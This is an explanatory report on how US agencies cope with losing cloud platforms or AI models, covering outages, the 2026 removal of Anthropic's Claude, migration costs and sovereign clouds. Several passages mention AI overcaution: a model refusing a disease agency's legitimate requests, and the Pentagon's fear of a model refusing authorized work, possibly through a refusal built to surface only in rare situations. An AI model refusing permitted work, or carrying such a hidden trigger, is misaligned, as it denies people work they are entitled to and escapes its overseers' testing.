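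Agencies have to do part of the work. AWS uses hybrid protection automatically when the customer's program supports it, so the benefits agency's 1990s payment program would probably keep using the old method until someone updated it. The agency also has to change the settings on its load balancers, which spread traffic across its servers. AWS records the method used for connections to several services, which helps the agency find programs that need updating. Stored files are less of a problem. AWS's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* explains that modern methods for encrypting them remain safe against quantum computers.

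One of Microsoft's main repairs since 2023 has been to keep signing keys in protected hardware, where a thief cannot copy them. This would not be enough if the mathematics of a signature method failed, because an attacker could then work out the key from public information and use it to forge login tokens. Nobody has said publicly that the new findings make this possible.

### Which attack steps the controls would have stopped

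According to Microsoft, ARTEX has helped attackers mainly with scouting networks, attacking credentials and exploiting web applications. The new controls fit the steps of the autumn 2026 attacks unevenly, and several of these judgments are guesses about what would have happened:

| Attack step | Control that fits it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Guess staff passwords | Phishing-resistant login | Stops it, though lockouts had already defeated Storm-0940's guessing |
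| Exploit a flaw in a website | MDASH or the website-testing agent | Removes some flaws beforehand |
| Find a program's secret in public code | Secret scanning and managed identities | Stops it if the program's owner uses them |
| Take over a supplier's application identities | The supplier's own protection of its credentials | Unknown, because the attackers' route isn't public |
| Log in to customers' tenants as that supplier | Automatic block on unusual logins | Stops it only if the login looks unusual |
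| Change administrator roles and add credentials | Detection, with somebody on call | Probably stops it within three hours |
| Copy the contents of a key vault in minutes | Narrow permissions set in advance | Limits the loss, since most responses come too late |
| Delete storage accounts over 18 hours | Detection, with somebody on call | Saves much of the data |
| Use AI to plan and run the attack | Limits on access to models | Delays attackers who lack another model |

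Newer encryption would have stopped none of these steps, because the attackers logged in and received readable data.

The largest remaining gap is the use of a supplier's valid credentials to read data. A detection system can pick up an intruder who changes roles or logs in from a strange address, but it may miss one who works from inside the supplier's own systems. A backup tool, for example, reads every mailbox and file each night, so a thief who does the same under its name looks like the normal backup. Since the tool can't work without that access, the benefits agency can only choose which suppliers to trust with it and keep its most sensitive records out of their reach.

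## What happens when a platform or model fails or is withdrawn, and can an agency move?

When a cloud platform breaks down, agencies mostly wait for the provider to repair it, which usually takes hours. Replacing an AI model takes longer, perhaps days or weeks if the agency's software already works with other models. Moving a whole agency to another cloud would probably take years, so it would not help in an emergency.

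### Outages with technical causes

On 20 October 2025 a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted online services around the world for about 15 hours. In Britain it affected several banks and the tax authority. AWS traced the fault to the address list for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Two copies of the program that updates the list were running, and the slower one replaced a new list with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses.

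AWS restored DynamoDB in about three hours. But the system that starts new servers relied on DynamoDB and had fallen so far behind that full recovery took until the afternoon. Some changes to users and permissions in other regions also depended on Northern Virginia, so an agency with a spare copy of its systems in Oregon might have kept them running but been unable to give anyone new access.

A cluster of outages followed in November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collect the explanations:

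| Date | Organisation | What stopped | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams, Copilot and other office tools | A failed server upgrade, then traced to a hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Departures nationwide, for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some customers' transactions | A software bug |
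| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | NSA | An internal classified network | Maintenance |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attacker caused them. No independent body has checked this.

Microsoft's outage is the most relevant to agencies that rent their office software. The company had begun installing the faulty network fix over the summer, and the defect went unnoticed for months. Trying an update on a few customers first might not catch such a fault. Copilot failed at the same time as the email and chat it works with, so agencies couldn't use it to work around the outage.

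### The NSA's three days

The NSA's outage was a side effect of a security repair. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not restarted properly after staff patched flaws in PHP, the programming language that was the subject of an urgent alert in October. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's explanation, and said its mission-critical capabilities kept working.

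When its classified internal network was disrupted, the NSA closed its headquarters to most employees by the evening of the first day. The network was working again on the second day, but leaders still staggered arrivals because logins put the most strain on it (Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). By Friday the agency was operating normally "with exceptions" (Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

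AI's role in this is uncertain. AI had recently helped find a large set of PHP flaws, but during the outage it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw that caused the NSA's trouble.

A repaired service may not be usable at once, because logins may have to be staggered. Suppose the benefits agency has 12,000 staff, and its login system can handle 50 people a minute after a restart. Letting everyone back in would take four hours.

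### When the government orders a model removed

In February 2026 agencies lost access to an AI model that was working normally. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems.

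The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records what agencies then did:

| Agency | Action | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared AI platform | 27 February |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked Claude | 27 February |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorize Claude | 28 February |
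| Treasury | Announced an end to all use; removed the models by the end of the week | 2 March |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended Claude for Government | 3 March |
| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools | Early March |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Told teams to pause funded work that used Anthropic's AI | Early March |
| Defense | Gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products | 5 March |

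The State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services, NASA and several others also cut off some or all access. On 2 March, Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, an agency would do this before it loses a model.

The court's record shows how fast agencies switched Claude off, but not how long they took to get a substitute working. One company serving the Food and Drug Administration changed to a rival model. Trade associations reported frozen partnerships, disrupted work, and some members having to re-engineer their government products. USAi already carried models from OpenAI and Google, so its users could probably switch most easily. The Defense Department's 180 days suggest that Claude was harder to remove from its systems.

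Anthropic had no way to access, alter or shut down its models once they were installed on the Defense Department's systems, and nobody disputed this in court. The order to cut off the models came from the government itself, although agencies often worry that a supplier will cut them off.

### Where the disputes stand

On 26 March, less than a month after the government's actions began, the California court blocked them while the case continued, but it did not require anyone to buy Claude. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that nine agencies, including Defense, Treasury and GSA, had broken the law by ordering an end to the use of its technology. Agencies can still stop using Anthropic for lawful reasons.

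The Defense Department had also acted under a second law, which Anthropic challenged in a separate case in Washington. The company lost that case by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorized national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Defense Department can therefore keep removing Claude and bar it from defence contracts, while GSA sells it to other agencies.

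Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

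The courts' views of the security risk are easier to reconcile than their verdicts. Anthropic can't change a model that is already installed, but it designs the next one. The Defense Department and cloud providers test each new model before use. This testing should reveal ordinary refusals, but is less certain to reveal a refusal designed to appear only in rare situations.

### Other ways to lose a model or a supplier

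On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). There seems to be no public list of agencies that relied on those models. An agency that used them to check its software for flaws would have lost nearly three weeks of work, unless an older model could do the job.

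Suppliers also leave for commercial reasons. GAO reports that the Department of Housing and Urban Development was partway through buying a cloud service when the vendor gave up its FedRAMP authorization because maintaining it cost too much. The department had to find another vendor and start again.

A model can also become partly unavailable to an agency if it keeps running but refuses some of the agency's work, such as a disease agency's questions about dangerous germs. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix this.

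### Physical damage

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third in Bahrain damaged it too. AWS confirmed the damage on its public status page and urged customers to move their work out of the Middle East.

A cloud region consists of several zones, each a group of data centres with its own power and network. The usual advice is to spread a system over more than one zone so that it survives a fire or power cut in any one of them. The strikes badly affected two of the Emirates region's three zones at once. Customers with copies in another country were in a much better position.

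Government-run data centres are vulnerable too. In September 2025, a battery fire at a state data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down more than 600 government systems. It also destroyed a storage service where civil servants kept their work files, which had no outside backup. Ukraine, by contrast, changed its law days before the Russian invasion in 2022 to allow government data to be moved to commercial clouds abroad. Microsoft later reported that an early missile attack hit a Ukrainian government data centre.

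### How long a move would take

Suppose the benefits agency decides to leave its cloud provider. It has 500 terabytes of data and 40 programs (all figures here are invented). Copying the data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take just under five days.

The programs take far longer to move. Each one uses the old provider's databases, logins and monitoring tools, so an engineer needs perhaps six months to adapt and test it. Moving forty programs would take one engineer 20 years, or a team of ten two years. The agency would pay for both clouds during much of that time.

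Changing only the AI model is easier. Suppose the agency keeps 300 old medical files with summaries that staff have approved. It can run the same files through a new model and have claims officers compare the new summaries with the approved ones. At ten minutes per file, two officers could finish the 50 hours of checking within a week. Without such a collection, the agency would first have to make one, probably while claims pile up.

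Agencies can prepare for these losses in several ways, but each covers only some of the causes:

| Remedy | Fault at the provider | Order against one model | Physical damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second cloud | Yes, if the two share nothing essential | No, if both offer only that model | Yes, if it is far enough away |
| Portable software and data | Shortens the move | Yes, if programs accept other models | Only if a copy survives |
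| Customer-held encryption keys | No | No | No |
| Isolated government region | Only faults that start outside it | No | No |
| Government-run open-weight model | Yes, for the AI work | Yes, unless the order covers that model | Only with a second site |
| Legal supervision of providers | Indirectly | No | Indirectly |

### A second cloud

A second cloud is the most direct protection against a provider's failure, but few agencies seem ready to use one as a backup. GAO distinguishes agencies that deliberately connect several clouds from those whose offices simply bought from different providers. An agency in the second group may have contracts with AWS, Microsoft and Google and still be unable to run its payment program anywhere but AWS.

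Officials at 11 of the 24 large agencies told GAO they had trouble using several providers. The Defense Department said using several takes more expertise, time, tools and money. The Office of Personnel Management had difficulty finding staff who know more than one cloud, and ten agencies struggled to hire or keep people with cloud skills in general. GAO recommended that the council of agencies' technology chiefs collect and share good examples, but the council didn't comment.

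GAO says that using several clouds can reduce the effects of an outage. But it asked agencies about buying and running the clouds, not about how the agencies fared when one failed, so its findings are better evidence of the burden of using several clouds than of the benefit.

The Defense Department also disputed GAO's advice to avoid dependence on one vendor. It argued that a provider's special features are often worth using, as long as the agency knows what it depends on and has a written exit plan for its most important systems. It also said that duplicating finished software, such as email, for a single purpose would be impractical and expensive. GAO replied that avoiding lock-in is established federal guidance. The department's approach seems more realistic for the benefits agency, which could prepare a second place to run monthly payments and accept that the staff newsletter will be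 offline for a day.

Keeping only a backup elsewhere is cheaper, but it protects the records much better than it keeps the service running. In May 2024 Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, because someone had left a setting blank. UniSuper had copies with another provider, which helped it recover, but members still couldn't see their accounts for about a week.

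### Two clouds that fail together

Suppose the benefits agency can make payments from either of two clouds, but staff and programs log in to both through the same identity service. Suppose also that each cloud and each identity service fails independently twice a year and is down for about nine hours a year in total. These figures are invented too.

With one cloud, the agency needs both the cloud and the identity service to work, so it loses about 17.5 hours of service a year. A second cloud removes nearly all the hours lost to cloud failures, but none of those lost to identity service failures, because nobody can log in to either cloud when the identity service is down, even if both are running.

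| Arrangement | Hours lost a year, instant switch | Hours lost if switching takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud, one identity service | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Two clouds, shared identity service | 8.8 | About 11 |
| Two clouds, each with its own identity service | Under 0.1 | About 4 |

The agency could pay for a second cloud and still lose more than half the hours it lost before. The shared service also creates a security problem, because an intruder who controls an administrator's account there can enter both clouds.

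Separate identity services fix this, but they need more upkeep and give an intruder two login systems to try. When a claims officer resigns, for example, somebody has to close two accounts. A simpler compromise is to keep a few emergency accounts in the second cloud that don't use the shared service. A handful of administrators could then start the payment run during an outage. The agency would have to guard those accounts closely and test them, since people tend to forget accounts they never use.

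Two clouds may share more than logins. Both may depend on the same network company, security tool or small supplier's backup program. The agency can find some of these shared dependencies by switching off one cloud when few people are using it, such as on a Sunday, and seeing what stops working.

### Portable software and data

Containers make software easier to move because they package a program with most of what it needs to run on different machines. Four agencies told GAO they use containers or similar methods as part of their plans to use several clouds. Veterans Affairs, for example, has run a shared container platform since 2021 that works in both its cloud and its own data centres.

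A container doesn't include the networks, long-term storage and permissions a program relies on. These differ from one cloud to the next, so engineers still have to adapt them. Labor Department officials said that code and containers can be vendor-neutral, but that the technology underneath, the pricing and the security rules usually aren't. Containers also need regular patching, and the tools that manage large numbers of them add security risks.

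Portability therefore makes a move faster, but still not quick. If portability cut the work on each of the benefits agency's 40 programs from six months to two, a team of ten would need eight months instead of two years. That would help when a contract ends or a provider raises its prices, but not during a 15-hour outage.

An agency can put its own small program between its software and the AI model. The claims website sends every request to that program, which passes it to the model the agency has chosen. If an order removes one model, engineers change one connection instead of forty. The replacement may still write worse summaries or respond differently to hidden instructions, so the agency also needs the saved test files.

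### Encryption keys the agency holds

Cloud providers normally store the keys that encrypt their customers' files. With customer-held keys, the agency keeps the keys in its own equipment or with another company, and the provider has to request each use. If the benefits agency leaves, it can destroy its keys to make any copies of its files that the provider still has unreadable. Customer-held keys also make it harder for the provider to hand over readable files under a court order without the agency noticing.

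Holding its own encryption keys helps an agency keep its data secret, but it doesn't help when the cloud is down. It also adds another way to fail, because if the agency's key equipment stops, the cloud can't open the files even though everything else works. If the agency lost the keys permanently, it would lose the data too.

Customer-held keys protect data less while it is in use, because the provider has to decrypt a file before a hosted model can read it. An intruder with a valid login also gets readable files. The keys are probably worth the trouble for archives and the most sensitive records, but less so for files that staff open all day.

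### Isolated government regions

Having its own logins and control plane protects a government region from some faults that begin in the commercial cloud, and probably would have protected it from the Entra flaw.

Isolation protects less against software errors, because the same provider writes the code for both kinds of region and sends updates to both. The NSA's outage happened on a classified network, which a routine repair disrupted for three days. An isolated region also has fewer data centres, so there may be fewer places to move work after a fire or an attack. Agencies tend to pay more for isolated regions and get new services later. An order against a model would also apply inside the region, as the Defense Department's removal of Claude from its own systems shows.

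### Models the government runs itself

An agency that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or retires that version. One such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was released in 2025 and can run on a single powerful AI chip.

To gain this independence, the benefits agency would need more money and staff. Suppose it buys two servers at $400,000 each, so that it has a backup if one fails, and hires four engineers at $200,000 a year each. The first year costs $1.6 million, four times the $400,000 it pays for the hosted service in the earlier example. Fifty agencies could spread the cost by sharing a platform, but they would then all depend on that platform.

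Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best hosted ones. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, and several US agencies barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products in 2025, so agencies can lose access to these models through political orders too. An agency that runs an open-weight model itself would also have to do its own security work, which small agencies already struggle to do. Publicly owned data centers can also catch fire, as the one in Daejeon did.

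A modest open-weight model may make more sense as a backup than as a permanent replacement. It might summarise medical files adequately for three weeks while the agency waits for a better model to return. Few agencies have described using such a backup during an outage, so there is little public evidence of how well they perform.

### Supervising critical suppliers

The European Union and Britain have gone further than the United States in supervising the suppliers that many organisations share. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial supervisors can inspect important technology companies and penalise those that don't cooperate. In November 2025 they named 19 companies subject to this oversight, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A broader EU law, NIS2, requires cloud providers to manage their security risks and give an early warning of a serious incident within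 24 hours.

Britain's rules for critical third parties took effect in January 2025 and let regulators demand tests and incident reports from suppliers to financial firms, but only from suppliers the Treasury has designated. The Treasury had designated none when AWS failed that October, and the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee asked why Amazon hadn't been designated.

A 1962 law lets American bank regulators examine banks' technology suppliers. No comparable regime covers suppliers to government agencies. The agencies rely instead on their contracts and on FedRAMP, which certifies particular services but doesn't supervise whole companies. The American power that received the most attention in 2026, the supply chain risk label, excludes a supplier, whereas a European or British designation applies to a supplier that customers are expected to keep using.

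Supervision can reveal shared weaknesses that no single customer sees, such as a login service that half the banks in a country rely on, but it can't supply a replacement when that service stops. Big providers can afford inspections more easily than small rivals, so the rules may strengthen the companies they cover. Customers may also treat designation as a seal of approval and prepare less. None of the 19 EU designations was in force during the October 2025 outage, so the outage doesn't show whether designation helps.

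### Europe's case for sovereign clouds

European governments worry, as American agencies mostly don't, that a foreign government could order their supplier to hand over data or stop serving them. In 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company couldn't guarantee French data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. The same year, the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor had lost access to a Microsoft email account after US sanctions, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 gave Europeans another example of how an American order can make a product unavailable.

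"Sovereign" clouds are meant to put data and operations under local legal control. France's SecNumCloud standard limits foreign ownership and requires protection from foreign law. In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids for up to €180 million of sovereign cloud services and said it would score bidders on factors such as ownership and dependence on foreign technology. American companies have responded by offering sovereign clouds in Europe. AWS opened one in Germany in January 2026, with staff in the EU and separate systems for logins and billing.

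Such a cloud may protect less than its name suggests. If its parent company is American, US law may still apply to it. If a European company runs the cloud on American software, the cloud needs updates from the American supplier. The service might continue for months without them, but known flaws would go unfixed and accumulate, which is more dangerous now that AI finds flaws so quickly.

A fully European cloud provider avoids most of that legal risk but may have less money for security and fewer sites. In 2021 a fire destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg belonging to OVHcloud, a French provider, and some customers lost their data for good. Governments that exclude American suppliers also have fewer companies to choose from, which can raise prices and concentrate government business in one favoured local provider.

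Sovereignty rules also don't protect agencies from their own government's decisions. A European government could still bar a supplier under its own laws, although Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the dispute could not have taken the same shape in Europe. If a government did so, its agencies would need a list of the programs that use the model and a tested substitute, as American agencies did in February.
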